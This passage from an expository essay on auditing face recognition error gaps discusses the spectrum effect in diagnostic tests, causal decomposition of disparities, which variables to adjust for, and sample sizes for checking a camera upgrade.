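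In all three cases, the share of blurred photographs falls from 30% to 10%. Susceptibility is an average over a particular set of blurred photographs, so it can change when the set changes, even if the model stays the same. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where one treatment can come in several versions. For instance, a mother who starts breastfeeding may continue for a few days or several months, so the average effect of starting in one study may not apply elsewhere.

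Diagnostic testing has a similar problem, called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the mix of people it is used on. Borderline cases are easier to misclassify than obvious ones, for the same reason that random noise causes more errors near a threshold. Places with less disease often have milder cases too, so sensitivity can be lower there.

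They describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Researchers first evaluate it on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and find 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the general population, where 10% have an infection, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. A doctor who relied on the hospital study would expect the test to be wrong for 3% of the general population, when it would be wrong for 10%. The doctor would also believe a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the true chance is 50%.

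The effect occurs in real tests, although its size varies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. In pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. Differences between types of patient can be larger. In one study of an exercise test for heart disease, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and by 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

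A face recognition audit based on clear portraits and a few very blurred pictures would be like the hospital study. Its values of *a* and *d* would be hard to apply to an airport, where most pictures fall in between.

### Choosing variables that someone could change

If the division depends so much on what auditors record, one could argue that they should record things that someone could change. The exposure part then becomes a forecast of the effect of changing them. Jackson and VanderWeele take this approach when they focus on "potentially manipulable targets" instead of the effect of race itself. It would sensibly settle the dispute about contrast. If better lighting would raise the contrast of group B's photographs, contrast is worth recording as an exposure.

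The reply narrows the choice of variables but still leaves more than one possible answer. In Jackson and VanderWeele's data, equalising test scores would remove 65% of the gap in imprisonment between Black and white men, whereas equalising years of schooling would remove 13%. Both are measures of education that policy could affect, so neither figure can be called the share of the gap "due to education". Jackson and VanderWeele suggest that the racial gap may have been wider in test scores than in years of schooling.

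Different parties can also change different things. A shop can replace its security cameras, but the police force that later searches the footage cannot. The developer may be able to change only the model. An audit for the shop might therefore treat blur as something to reduce, while an audit of the developer might hold it constant.

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, warns against treating every unchangeable characteristic as an acceptable reason for a gap. Doctors cannot change a patient's age, genes or medical history, but they can adapt treatment to them, and failing to do so may be unjust. Similarly, people should not have to change their skin colour or accent to suit a recogniser, but a developer can make the recogniser work for them. Holding such features constant could hide the failure the audit was meant to find.

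Leaving out a feature can hide a failure too. In Jackson's example, Black patients are younger on average than white patients. Blood pressure is harder to control in older people, so comparing the groups without adjusting for age would make the disparity look too small. Leaving out blur can have the same effect. Suppose the system fails on 5% of sharp photographs in both groups. In group A, 30% of photographs are blurred and the system fails on 25% of those. In group B, 10% are blurred and it fails on 65% of those. Both groups then have an error rate of 11%, so there is no gap to divide, even though the system does much worse on B's blurred photographs than on A's.

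Jackson proposes using the purpose of the analysis to decide which differences are fair to adjust for. If a regulator ranked clinics without adjusting for how ill their patients were, clinics might avoid the most complicated patients. Similarly, ranking face recognition suppliers without adjusting for image quality could discourage them from serving places with poor cameras. Deciding what to adjust for therefore requires judgements about fairness and incentives that cannot be derived from a formula.

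The forecast also needs the usual causal assumptions, including that the change has the same effect as the differences already in the data. That assumption failed in the camera example, even though the team could change the blur.

A team can test this prediction by installing the new cameras at a few sites first. With about 1,600 new photographs of group B, the margin of error for the overall error rate would be 1.5 points, just small enough to distinguish 10.5% from the predicted 9%. The roughly 160 photographs that were still blurred would be more informative. If 60% of them produced errors, the margin of error would be about 8 points, and the team could be fairly sure that the original figure of 45% no longer applied.
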